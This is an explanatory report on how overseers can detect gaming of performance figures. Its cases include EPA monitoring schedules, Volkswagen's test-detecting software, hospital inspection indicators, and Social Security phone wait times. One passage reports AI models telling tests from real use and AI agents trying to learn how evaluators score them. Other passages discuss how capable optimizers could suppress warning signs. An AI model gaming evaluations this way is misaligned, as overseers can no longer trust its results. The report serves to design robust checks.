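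A 1.6 per cent gap is small. If particles near the ground followed the same pattern, the official average would be about 1.3 per cent too low. But the gap exceeded 7 per cent in places where the previous month's readings had been above the annual legal standard, which is where accurate figures matter most. A gap of that size would make the average about 5.5 per cent too low.

Local governments seem to have been involved. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad, and Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. Each warning may have been justified and may have made the air cleaner that day, but timing them this way was gaming because it made monitored days less representative of the rest.

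The satellite has limits too. It passes at about 10.30 in the morning, measures the whole column of air rather than the air people breathe, and gives one value for an area 10 kilometres square. *Satellite monitoring for air quality and health* notes that the great advantage of satellites over ground monitors is coverage. A factory owner who knew when the satellite passed would also gain little from timing emissions around it, because Zou's satellite readings didn't determine whether an area had broken the law.

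The EPA's inspector general repeated the comparison for 2014 to 2020 and got mixed results. Around sites that monitored one day in three, where Zou had found almost no gap, pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. Part of the difference may come from the comparison data, which combined satellite readings with weather data and readings from ground monitors. Ground monitors provide no readings on days when they are off, so the comparison data may itself vary with the monitoring schedule. The inspector general did not identify wrongdoing at any particular site.

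The EPA agreed to stop publishing the calendar and to screen regularly for suspicious sites. Withholding the calendar may not achieve much, because anyone who learns one date in a six-day cycle can work out the rest, and state and local agencies still receive the dates even though Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments. Random dates would be better, but technicians have to collect the filters by hand, and a fixed route is cheaper. Measuring every day also costs more, about $41,000 a year per site compared with $21,000, in EPA figures from 1993.

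Live access to a monitor's readings is even more useful to a polluter than the monitoring schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a Texas company that in 2017 received a nearby monitor's readings from the state every five minutes and allegedly adjusted its emissions to keep the readings low. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

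### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test, so the company did not need to know the test's date. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, at a fixed sequence of speeds that no ordinary journey would follow. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected this sequence and cut them back in normal driving.

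Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between diesel cars' emissions in official tests and on the road by driving them on American roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to about 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that lowered emissions during official tests in about 11 million cars worldwide.

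The cars would have passed any number of additional laboratory tests, even surprise ones. The road measurement worked because the software treated it as an ordinary drive. The hidden audit items proposed for school tests rely on the same principle.

Test callers need to meet this condition too. If they all ask the same scripted question, or never have a complicated case, an office may learn to recognise them and send them to its best staff. More varied and realistic calls reveal more, but they make it harder to compare offices.

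Researchers have found that current AI models can often tell a test from real use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to learn how evaluators were scoring them. An overseer should therefore be cautious about treating good results in trials, even unannounced ones, as a reason to approve an automated benefits service.

### What inspectors miss

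Most inspections depend partly on the inspector's judgement, unlike timing with a stopwatch, which gives much the same result whoever does it. Olken's experiment offers an unusual way to check how much the inspector matters, because the government auditors and the engineers filled in the same checklist for the same villages, usually within a few months of each other.

The auditors' and engineers' ratings agreed only weakly. Among villages in the same subdistrict, one that the auditors rated one standard deviation better on construction quality was only 0.11 standard deviations better in the engineers' ratings. For paperwork, the figure was 0.27. The auditors' construction ratings did not predict how much money was missing, but their paperwork ratings did: a village rated one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing.

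This result is surprising because physical inspection might seem the more direct evidence. But a road can look sound and contain too little rock. An inspector who walks along it doesn't rely on the village's records, but hasn't measured the amount of rock either.

Auditors also reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of villages. Most of these problems were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or incorrect tendering, and very few, if any, would have supported a prosecution. Because nearly every village had a problem, finding one did little to distinguish honest villages from dishonest ones. Inspectorates could make their reports more informative by recording quantities where possible, such as the number of claimants who left the queue before being seen, alongside an overall grade.

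Hamblin and Shuker object that independent validation adds a second layer of expense, because it means collecting data about the collection of data. The Indonesian audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468, so they seem to have paid for themselves. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less, though he didn't test this. For most public services, the benefit is harder to measure in money.

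### How strong the evidence is

Suppose the 400 test calls show that the benefits office answers 70 per cent of calls within five minutes, not the 90 per cent it reported. Chance can't explain a gap of 20 points. This gap is much stronger evidence of a misleading figure than a fast gain or a rise in complaints, because the test calls and the office's figure are supposed to measure the same thing.

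A gap between the waiting times an office reports and those test callers record doesn't yet prove gaming, because the office may start its clock later, for example when a caller leaves the recorded menu. If the gap remains once both use the same starting point, it is much more likely to have appeared if the office is gaming the figure than if it isn't, and the next step is to find out who produced the office's figure and how.

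Agreement between the two numbers is less informative, because it is reassuring only if the office could not predict when the calls would come, the calls resembled normal ones, and the callers' employer did not depend on the office for work. The American monitoring calendar made the timing of measurements predictable, the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did not resemble normal driving, and the Gujarat auditors depended for work on the firms they audited. Even when an inspection meets all three conditions, its grade is weaker evidence than a measurement, because two competent inspectors may disagree.

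A capable optimizer may eventually defeat any check made while it is delivering the service. It is much harder to defeat a measurement of actual outcomes made after ordinary service has ended. Olken's engineers, for example, dug into roads that villagers had already finished. An overseer of an automated benefits office could similarly take a random sample of people who contacted the office six months ago and, with their consent, check their bank records to see whether they received the right amount of money. The software could not have detected a test, because the sampled claims were all real.

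Such a check comes too late to help the people in the sample quickly, and reviewers still have to work out what each person was owed. Like the random sample of decisions, it has to include people who gave up on their claims.

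## Combining the signs into a judgement

Test calls and checks on finished cases cost money, so an overseer usually has to rely on weaker signs to decide which offices to check. Any one sign can be misleading, and combining several wrongly can mislead the overseer badly.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose an overseer of 400 benefits offices believes, from past investigations, that a quarter of them are gaming their satisfaction scores. That makes 100 gaming offices and 300 honest ones. A warning sign appears in 60 per cent of the gaming offices and 10 per cent of the honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 6.

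The sign appears in 60 gaming offices and 30 honest ones, so an office that shows it has a 67 per cent chance (60 in 90) of gaming. Of the 310 offices that don't show it, 40 are gaming, so the chance falls to 13 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The odds of gaming start at 1 to 3. Seeing the sign multiplies them by 6, to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent. Not seeing it multiplies them by 40/90, to about 0.15 to 1, or 13 per cent.

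Now suppose that the gaming offices are all skilled enough to suppress the sign until it appears in only 10 per cent of them. The sign then appears in 10 gaming offices and 30 honest ones, and is absent from 90 gaming offices and 270 honest ones. Whether or not the sign appears, the probability that an office is gaming stays at 25 per cent. The overseer could announce that 360 of the 400 offices had passed, but would have learned nothing about which ones were honest.

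A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the optimizer is more capable, and the overseer usually won't know how capable each office is. If half of the gaming offices are ordinary gamers and half are capable optimizers, one clean result lowers the probability that an office is gaming from 25 to 19 per cent. Repeating the check helps at first, because ordinary gamers eventually show the sign. But capable optimizers pass as often as honest offices do, so no number of clean results can bring the probability below 14 per cent, the share of capable optimizers in a group of 50 of them and 300 honest offices. Only a check that they can't suppress would lower it further.

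Gaming offices can also suppress a warning sign too much. If only 2 per cent of them showed it, well below the rate among honest offices, a clean record would become slightly suspicious, with a 27 per cent chance that the office was gaming. Xiamen's 99.94 per cent of "very satisfied" ratings is suspicious for this reason.

The starting probability matters as much as the sign. Bevan and Hood (2006) warn that openly monitoring death rates among doctors' patients to catch another Harold Shipman would probably put many innocent doctors under suspicion. Suppose one doctor in 10,000 were a murderer, and murderers were 100 times as likely as other doctors to show a sign. About 99 of every 100 doctors who showed it would be innocent.

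### Signs that share a cause

The likelihood ratios of two signs can be multiplied only if, among honest offices, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have the other, and the same is true among gaming offices. If so, two signs with ratios of 6 each have a combined ratio of 36, which would raise the probability of gaming from 25 to 92 per cent.

The signs are often not independent. A shortage of trained caseworkers, for example, could cause a rise in both upheld complaints and successful appeals in an honest office. Suppose 60 gaming offices and 30 honest ones have the first sign, and 80 per cent of those gaming offices and 50 per cent of those honest ones also have the second. Both signs then appear in 48 gaming offices and 15 honest ones, so the probability of gaming is 76 per cent. Once the overseer has seen the first sign, the second multiplies the odds of gaming by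 only 80/50, or 1.6. If the two signs always appeared together, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 67 per cent.

Clean results can also share a cause. An office may pass every check because it has obtained the overseer's list of them, in which case ten clean results are little better evidence of genuine improvement than one.

### How a regulator combined 150 indicators

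The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and social care in England. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which scored hospital trusts on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, patient surveys and reports from whistleblowers. CQC tried to combine these weak signs into one judgement of each trust, though it wanted to predict poor care rather than detect gaming.

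Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total, and 7 per cent or more put it in the highest of six risk bands. Every indicator had the same weight, so staff flu vaccination counted as much as a death rate. If all 150 indicators applied to a trust, elevated risks on three would give it 6 points out of 300, or 2 per cent, and put it in the lowest-risk band even if all three concerned deaths.

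Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections at 90 trusts. Large teams of inspectors rated each trust outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. Trusts in the three highest-risk bands accounted for 39 of the 82 inspections that led to one of the two lower ratings, and 11 of the 21 that led to one of the two higher ratings. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so a high-risk score was, if anything, slightly more common among the better-rated trusts. The predictions were right 48 per cent of the time, while predicting a lower rating every time would have been right 80 per cent of the time.

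The highest band on its own was somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. It contained 6 of the 13 inadequate trusts and 21 of the other 90, so inadequate trusts were about twice as likely as the others to be in it. Of the trusts in that band, 22 per cent were rated inadequate, compared with 13 per cent of all trusts. With so few inadequate trusts, this difference could be chance. CQC may also have used other information to decide whom to visit first, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was.

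Equal weighting might have been the problem, so Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) estimated the weights from the data in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* They had complete figures on 57 indicators for 120 trusts. They fitted a model to the half that CQC had inspected first and used it to predict the ratings of the other half. The model gave the correct rating for every trust in the first half but for only 24 per cent of those in the second, one percentage point better than chance.

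The perfect result in the first half came from overfitting. With 57 weights to adjust and only about 60 trusts, a model can match almost any set of ratings. In the model Allen and colleagues fitted to all 120 trusts, worse scores on some indicators went with better ratings. Splitting the trusts by date may have made the test harder, because most of the good and outstanding trusts were in the later half. But machine-learning methods didn't produce a useful model either.

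CQC's scoring also discarded information. Among the safety indicators, 94 per cent of scores were "no evidence of risk". Allen and colleagues point out that a trust just inside the threshold on every indicator would appear to have no risk. A trust that knew the thresholds and was good at gaming them would aim for that position.

Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, had more success with simpler data. They averaged the star ratings that patients had given on NHS feedback sites and Facebook in the 90 days before each of 456 inspections, and used software to rate patients' tweets on the same scale. Hospitals with higher averages tended to get better inspection ratings. If CQC had visited only the 80 lowest-scoring of 262 hospitals, it would have given 70 of them (88 per cent) one of the two lower ratings, compared with 72 per cent if it had picked 80 at random.

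These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for separating poor hospitals from good ones, but only about 1.6 for finding the very worst. The 80 hospitals included 14 of the 30 inadequate ones, so patient feedback missed about half of them, much as CQC's own tool had missed about half of the inadequate trusts.

Griffiths and Leaver thought some gaming was inevitable if CQC adopted their score, but that the volume of comments would limit how much anyone could distort it by hand. Software that writes convincing comments in many styles weakens that protection. The study required only ten comments for a score, so a hospital with ten comments averaging three stars could reach four by adding ten invented five-star reviews.

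### Whether the indicators or the inspections were at fault

When indicators fail to predict inspection ratings, either the indicators or the ratings may be poor. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 members of inspection teams to rate ten short extracts from inspection reports, then simulated group ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, groups of five scored 0.85 for their ratings and 0.55 for identifying which aspect of care an extract concerned, such as safety or leadership. One extract divided individual inspectors almost equally between "good" and "requires improvement", the boundary that matters most for deciding whom to visit. The inspectors all read the same extracts, whereas two teams at the same hospital might notice different things.

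Inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong. Henderson, Gurol‐Urganci and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes*, compared CQC's ratings of 156 maternity units with the records of 501,719 women who gave birth there. Severe complications affected 1.2 per cent of mothers in outstanding units, 1.3 per cent in good ones and 1.0 per cent in units with the two lower ratings. For babies the figures were 4.3, 4.0 and 3.4 per cent. After adjustment for differences between the women and between the units, chance could explain all the gaps.

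The maternity study covered only single babies born at term, and units that keep careful records may report more complications. Inspectors also consider things these outcomes don't measure, such as how kindly staff treat patients. But Bevan and Hood cite a similar result from another study, which found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their intensive care.

Both the indicators and the inspections were probably at fault. Patient feedback predicted the ratings to some extent, so the ratings were not pure noise and a better set of indicators should have predicted them too. But the ratings are a doubtful guide to clinical quality, so even a tool that predicted them perfectly would be just as doubtful. Griffiths and Leaver also suggest that inspectors may give too much weight to patients' satisfaction, which would mean that feedback and ratings agreed partly because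 both reflected it.

CQC later replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a system called Insight. According to King's College London's *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals*, the regulator first looked for the indicators and combinations of indicators most strongly related to its ratings. This method has the same risk of overfitting unless the regulator then tests its choices on inspections it did not use to make them.

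### Which signs survive a capable optimizer

The table shows how well each sign holds up against an optimizer with one of the three abilities.

| Sign | Knows which checks the overseer runs | Recognises when it is being checked | Can influence the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausibly fast gain | Weakens: the office can spread the gain over several quarters | Survives: the comparison covers every period | Fails: the office supplies the figure and can report any pace |
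| Irregular patterns in the records | Fails: altering every record slightly leaves no spike | Survives: the test covers every record | Fails: the office writes the records |
| Targeted indicator rises, untargeted one does not | Weakens: the office can prepare for both, if that is worth the effort | Weakens: a separate audit test is obvious, though hidden items are not | Fails: the office can keep weak cases out of both measures |
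| Satisfaction rises while complaints or appeals worsen | Weakens: the office can take more care over people likely to appeal | Survives: the complaints and appeals are real, so there is no test to spot | Fails: the office can add hurdles or talk people out of complaining |
| Surprise visits or test calls contradict the figure | Survives: the office can't predict the time or the caller | Fails: the office can give testers special treatment | Fails: an auditor who depends on the office may be lenient |
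| Randomly chosen finished cases contradict the figure | Survives: the office can't predict which cases reviewers will pick | Survives: staff handled the cases before anyone chose them | Weakens: the office may supply the files or the list of cases |

The most serious problem is an office that can influence the check used to judge it. This influence also makes the signs depend on one another, because an office that controls its own records can make several signs look good at once. Reviewing finished cases is the most robust check, provided that someone outside the office keeps the list reviewers choose from.

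### Designing the checks

Before seeing the figures, an overseer should write down which pattern would suggest gaming and how large it must be. If an overseer checks an honest office against 20 independent measures, and each has a one in 20 chance of looking suspicious by luck alone, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The overseer can then easily think of a reason why that measure was the important one.

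Ofqual, England's exams regulator, uses a rule of this sort to judge whether pupils have really improved. Each year a sample of 15- and 16-year-olds sits the National Reference Test in English or maths, and Ofqual compares the results with those from 2017 (Ofqual, *The 2026 National Reference Test*, 2026). Before adjusting grades in GCSEs, the national exams for that age group, Ofqual (2025) expects a difference that chance would produce no more than one time in 100. It also considers whether the mix of pupils or their motivation has changed. Under these principles, Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) required exam boards to take the maths results into account, but found no clear, sustained change in English.

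As with the American NAEP, nobody gains much by preparing for the National Reference Test (NRT). Ofqual's *The NRT teachers’ and headteachers’ guide* calls it "no-stakes" because neither pupils nor schools receive results. A school that coached its few dozen participants would hardly affect a national figure based on more than 13,500 pupils. An overseer of benefits offices should likewise keep some measures out of all bonuses, rankings and targets used to train software.

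Even an unrewarded measure may need replacing once people learn what it contains. Ofqual instead reuses the same test papers each year and, according to the education magazine Tes, keeps them confidential. Reusing questions makes results easy to compare across years, but a single leak could spoil the whole series. Rotating the questions limits the damage, but a change in the results may then come from the new questions, as with the linking error in American state tests. An overseer can reduce this problem by running the old and new measures together for a year.

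Some checks should go to randomly chosen offices, whatever signs they show. These checks can catch an optimizer that has suppressed every sign. Because they include offices that don't look suspicious, they also let an overseer estimate how common gaming is and how often honest offices show each sign, which are needed to apply Bayes' rule. Where poor performance is common, random visits may be almost as efficient as targeted ones. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that CQC might do better to visit every trust in turn or choose at random, because four-fifths of the inspections in their study had ended in one of the two lower ratings.

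The visits should also be unannounced. An interviewee in *Accounting for failure*, a study of hospital regulation, described hospitals that gave inspectors a special welcome and sent less presentable people on leave for the day.

A sign should lead to an investigation before any penalty. In the worked example, 30 of the 90 offices with the sign are honest, and automatic penalties would punish them too. Such penalties would also give every office a reason to suppress the sign, which would soon make it less useful even for catching ordinary gamers. If an office is honest, the investigation may still reveal a problem that needs fixing.

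### Secret checks and public accountability

An office can defeat a check more easily if it knows the details, but citizens and staff have a fair claim to know how the government judges a public service. Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, argue for making assessment less predictable. During the first two years of star ratings, hospital managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess them, like students who haven't seen the exam questions and are safest studying the whole syllabus. Bevan and Hood suggest making the weight given to each target unpredictable too. They retell a story, possibly untrue, of a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. A manager who might be judged on either the tonnage or the number of nails would have more reason to make useful ones.

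Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse this idea mathematically. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. A worker who knows the rewards concentrates on the easier task. If the worker dislikes risk and can't tell which task will pay more, doing some of both is safer. The uncertainty burdens the worker, but in some settings keeping the reward scheme secret is still better overall than disclosing it.

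This argument may not apply to software. Training a system to maximise its average score does not penalise risk, so the system might still put all its effort into the easier task. An overseer could counter this by scoring the system on whichever task it performs worse.

Secrecy has drawbacks even where it reduces gaming. Managers can lose their jobs over a rating, and they can't properly challenge a method they haven't seen. Bevan and Hood accept that too much uncertainty makes managers fatalistic, as if the rating were a lottery, and that announcing an inspection can prompt an organisation to examine itself. A secret method also lets the overseer cheat, because a ministry that wanted good news could wait for the results and then choose the measures that had improved.

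A decision rule can be public and still be hard to game. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) design rules for people who know the rules and will respond to them. They model how hard it is for people to manipulate each kind of behaviour, then look for a rule that still works after people have adapted to it. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed those from standard machine learning. However, the method depends on knowing how hard manipulation is, and manipulation can quickly become easier when software can write a complaint, a review or a decision letter for almost nothing.

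An overseer can avoid much of the conflict by publishing the procedure and keeping only the random draw secret. It can announce that reviewers will decide 400 finished claims again, how a computer will pick them, and what result would lead to an investigation. Nobody, including the overseer, knows which claims will be picked until the draw. Bevan and Hood describe such a system as transparent in process and in retrospect, but not in real time.

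Some measures, such as an unrewarded survey, may have to stay secret for longer. The overseer could give an independent auditor a description of the survey and the pattern expected under gaming, and publish both after two or three years. The auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results. Until then, citizens would have to trust the auditor, and someone on the auditor's staff might leak the questions to a friend in one of the offices.

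## The signs applied to the US Social Security telephone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, received about 94 million calls to its national 800 number in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Its headline figure for the line, the *average speed of answer*, fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. Critics said callers were really waiting much longer, but the two sides were mostly describing the same calls in different ways. Few other disputes over a citizen-facing metric have produced as many figures to compare.

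### How the dispute unfolded

In spring 2025 the agency's website showed the public the current wait on hold, the current wait for a callback and the number of people in each queue. The agency took the page down on 6 June. The replacement kept the average speed of answer but dropped the live waits, according to *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics*, a Washington Post article (Kornfield and Natanson, 2025). A spokesperson said the agency was updating its measures to better reflect people's real experiences. Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, gave members of Congress another reason, which was that seeing a wait of an hour and a half would discourage people from calling (USA Today, 2025). That may be true, but people could also have used the figure to choose a quieter time to call.

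Staff of Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, then tested the line. Between 12 and 20 June they called 51 times, about once an hour through the working day, and held for an employee instead of taking a callback. Her office's log shows that an employee answered 19 of the calls, after an average wait of 102 minutes. The agency's system cut off 23 calls, and the staff gave up on the other nine.

Warren's office compared its staff's average wait of 102 minutes with the agency's claim of waits as low as 12. A fairer comparison is with other callers who stayed on hold. They waited an average of 64.5 minutes that month, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The time of day may explain much of the remaining gap. The staff got through on all six of their 9 a.m. calls, after an hour on average, but on none of the 22 they made at 2 p.m.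 or later. If most successful callers call early in the day, the official average would be lower than the staff's. Warren's staff had a political interest in finding long waits, but they published every call, so readers can check their arithmetic.

In September the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reported that the agency had removed more than 45 measures from its website. According to Fox News' *'PROTECT AND PRESERVE'*, Bisignano replied that the performance page now had 30 data elements, compared with 11 under the previous administration. They disagree partly about the starting point. In October 2024 the page's only telephone measure was the average speed of answer. The agency added many more in March 2025, including hold and callback times, but had removed most of them by July. It had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year, and each could decide what to publish.

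Warren also asked the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, for an audit, and Bisignano agreed. The audit, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025), came out in December and found that the published telephone figures were accurate and that service had improved. The agency announced this in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (Social Security Administration, 2025).

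Three months later, The Washington Post's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had also included the "total wait time" for a caller to reach an employee, which averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. According to the draft's revision history, someone deleted this figure after the agency reviewed the document.

### How a callback becomes a wait of zero

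When the expected wait is more than five minutes, the telephone system offers to call people back. If a caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero minutes, however long the callback takes. In fiscal 2025, 23.8 million callers reached an employee through a callback and 9.3 million by holding, so most of the waits in the headline average were recorded as zero.

The headline figure can therefore fall while callers wait longer. In January 2025, about 30 per cent of the callers who got through stayed on hold, for an average of 100 minutes. The rest waited an average of 152 minutes for a callback. If only 10 per cent had stayed on hold, the headline figure would have been 10 minutes instead of 30, but the average caller would have waited 147 minutes instead of 136.

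The audit contains enough information to estimate the total wait. Let A be the headline average, Q the average wait of people who held, and C the average wait for a callback. Since everyone else counts as zero, A is Q multiplied by the share of callers who held, which makes that share A/Q. The remaining callers waited C, so:

total wait = A + (1 − A/Q) × C

The last column of the table is an original calculation from the audit's figures. Neither the agency nor the inspector general has published it.

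| Month | Headline average (A) | Wait on hold (Q) | Wait for a callback (C) | Share who held (A/Q) | Estimated total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 min | 51 min | 109 min | 25% | 94 min |
| January 2025 | 30 min | 100 min | 152 min | 30% | 136 min |
| September 2025 | 7 min | 19 min | 62 min | 37% | 46 min |

The formula assumes that everyone who got through either held the whole time or accepted the first callback offer. Some people held for a while and accepted a later offer, so their time on hold counts towards A but not Q. This seems to make little difference, since the formula implies that 27 per cent of callers held, using the annual averages in Nextgov, and the actual counts give 28 per cent. The estimate also leaves out everyone who never got through and time spent in the automated menu, which averaged only about 2.6 minutes.

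The estimates run from 46 minutes to 2 hours 16 minutes, which closely matches the range in the unpublished draft, so the inspector general had probably combined the same figures in much the same way. The deletion hid less than it might seem, because the final audit still gave the hold and callback times and explained the rule about zeros. But readers now had to calculate a figure that the draft had stated.

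There could be a legitimate reason for leaving the figure out. An hour waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than an hour on hold, so an agency could reasonably object to adding the two together. Agencies also routinely review draft audits. But neither the agency nor the inspector general answered The Washington Post's questions about the change. Two people familiar with the meetings said that the acting inspector general met Bisignano regularly, gave him information about her work and wanted to keep a good relationship with him. An auditor who works this way is less independent of the agency than an inspector general is supposed to be.

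The finding that the figures were accurate is better supported, because the auditors recalculated them from the telephone system's data. Recalculating them could reveal mistakes or false entries, but not whether the average speed of answer was a good measure of waiting.

The measure predates Bisignano. The agency must already have been counting callbacks as zero-minute waits in October 2024, under the previous administration, because the average wait could not otherwise have been 13 minutes when people who stayed on hold waited 51. Under Bisignano, the agency stopped publishing the two waits that would have put the 13 minutes in context. This is closer to selective publication than to gaming, because it changed what citizens could see but not how the agency calculated the measure.

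### The evidence that waits really fell

The agency has a strong case that waits fell during fiscal 2025. Between October and September, the headline average fell by 45 per cent, the hold time by 63 per cent, the callback time by 43 per cent and the estimated total by 51 per cent. The number of calls abandoned in the queue also fell, from 1.6 million a month to 911,000. If the agency had improved the headline average only by steering more people towards callbacks, the hold and callback times would not both have fallen so far.

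Added staff could also explain why the gain came so quickly. The headline average fell 44 per cent in one month, from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. That July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the 800 number, which raised the number of people available to answer it by 24 per cent. When callers are arriving almost as fast as staff can answer them, a modest increase in staff can greatly shorten the queue. The auditors did not check the staffing figures, but Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025) also reported the transfers at the time.

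A new telephone system, in use since August 2024, also helped. The old system began turning callers away at about 12,000 calls across all its queues, while some individual queues in the new one could hold up to 40,000. After the audit, Moore, writing for a seniors' organisation that had doubted the agency's figures, concluded that the agency might finally be on the right track.

### The calls that no average includes

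About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service, and none of the average wait times includes them. Employees answered about 33 million calls, so roughly 43 per cent of the calls that sought an employee failed to reach one. The share of people who never reached an employee was probably lower, since someone who gets a busy message may call again and get through.

Some of these callers hung up while on hold, and others didn't answer when the system called them back. The agency also cancelled any callback it hadn't made by the end of the day. Someone who asked for a callback at 2 p.m. and waited all afternoon without getting one would not appear in the average callback time. Leaving out some of the longest waits makes the average look better on the worst days.

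Turning people away can also shorten the queue for everyone else. March 2025 was the line's worst month that year for busy messages. A change in the law had brought a surge of calls, and 29 per cent of attempts to reach an employee got a busy message. The headline average still improved that month, from 26 minutes to 20, so an overseer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

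The agency's claim to have served more people needs similar care. It served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65 per cent more than the year before, but that total includes people who dealt only with the automated system. According to the audit, automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. A later table that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins shows a higher starting point, nearly a million a month in early fiscal 2024. Even on those figures, automation accounted for 94 per cent of the growth in callers served between the first seven months of fiscal 2024 and the same months of fiscal 2025.

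Some of that growth may come from how the agency counted calls. Until April 2025 it counted each automated response instead of each call, so a person who asked two questions could appear as two callers. Auditors confirmed these counts only from May 2025 onwards. The agency's figures show automation handling about 3.5 million calls a month before May and 2.0 million afterwards, although the end of the spring surge would also have lowered the number.

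Nobody has good evidence of whether automation helped these people. The system recorded callers as abandoning it only if they left without giving a response or completing a task, so someone who got an irrelevant answer and hung up would apparently count as served. In the agency's post-call survey, 87 per cent of respondents said their issue had been resolved on the first contact, but the survey was open only to people who had spoken to an employee. Like the benefits office that surveyed only resolved cases, the agency left out the people most likely to be dissatisfied, including everyone who gave up. The agency also collects comments about automation through its website, but people who phone because they can't use the internet are unlikely to leave one.

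### What happened in the field offices

The employees who moved to the phones came from the 1,231 field offices where people apply for benefits and sort out problems in person. They did no office work on the days they answered the 800 number. Managers told the auditors that they had been monitoring the offices and found no major issues. The auditors did not examine the offices or the calls made directly to those offices, so they could not say whether the faster telephone line had made service worse elsewhere. That kind of harm occurred at the Bristol eye service, where meeting one target delayed other patients.

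According to the agency's table, employees answered 6.6 million more calls to the 800 number in October–April of fiscal 2026 than in the same months of fiscal 2024, an increase of 40 per cent. But they answered 2.9 million fewer calls to field offices, even though people made almost as many calls to those offices as before. Across both, employees answered 12 per cent more calls. These figures suggest a real gain, especially since the agency had 15 per cent fewer permanent staff, but a much smaller one than the increase on the 800 number alone.

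Waits for visitors to field offices fell by 30 per cent over the same period, from 29.7 to 20.8 minutes, but much of this fall came from a rise in the share of visitors with an appointment, from 5 to 33 per cent. These visitors wait only about six minutes after they arrive. If the overall figure is an average across all visitors, people without an appointment waited about 31 minutes in 2024 and 28 in 2026, a fall of only 9 per cent. The overall fall is therefore weaker evidence against the fear of neglect than it seems.

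The office figure leaves out most of the time people wait for an appointment, much as the telephone figure leaves out most of the time they wait for a callback. In June 2025 the agency's website gave the average wait for a field office appointment as 34 days. Romig and O'Connor (2026), in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, report that in August 2025 more than half of people applying for retirement or survivors' benefits were waiting over a month for an appointment, and that the agency no longer publishes this figure regularly. Their think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, is a prominent critic of the staff cuts, but the August figures came from Bisignano.

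Accounts from the offices also suggest that the transfers caused problems. NPR's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times are putting a strain* reports that when the employee who covered the phones at an office in Monroe, Michigan, moved to the 800 number, everyone else had to share the work. In *Survey Responses from Advocates and Representatives in the Field* (2026), people who help claimants reported that they still needed to reach particular employees, which a national telephone line doesn't easily allow. Neither source can show how common these problems are.

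### Comparisons with 2024 and the claim for 2026

Callers who got through at the end of fiscal 2025 waited about half as long as those at the beginning, but more than six times as long as the headline average. It is much less certain that they waited less than callers in fiscal 2024, the comparison the agency now prefers.

The headline average peaked at 42 minutes in November 2023 and fell to 12 by September 2024. Romig and O'Connor say callbacks began in 2024. If almost nobody could use one in November 2023, 42 minutes was close to the true average wait that month, slightly less than the 46 minutes estimated for September 2025. In that case, the headline average fell by 83 per cent between November 2023 and September 2025 even though the true average wait did not fall.

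That comparison may be unfair to the new system. The old one turned people away sooner, which kept waits down for those who got into the queue. Some callers who waited an hour in 2025 might have heard only a busy message in 2023. The auditors did not check the data from fiscal 2024, and the hold and callback times they published begin in October 2024, so the audit can't show whether the comparison is fair.

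In June 2026 Bisignano told Congress that the average speed of answer had been under five minutes in May. Advisor Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026) reports that this was 89 per cent below the record high of 42 minutes. The fall from the May 2025 average of 11.6 minutes was about 60 per cent. That is still a large improvement, and both months used the same telephone system.

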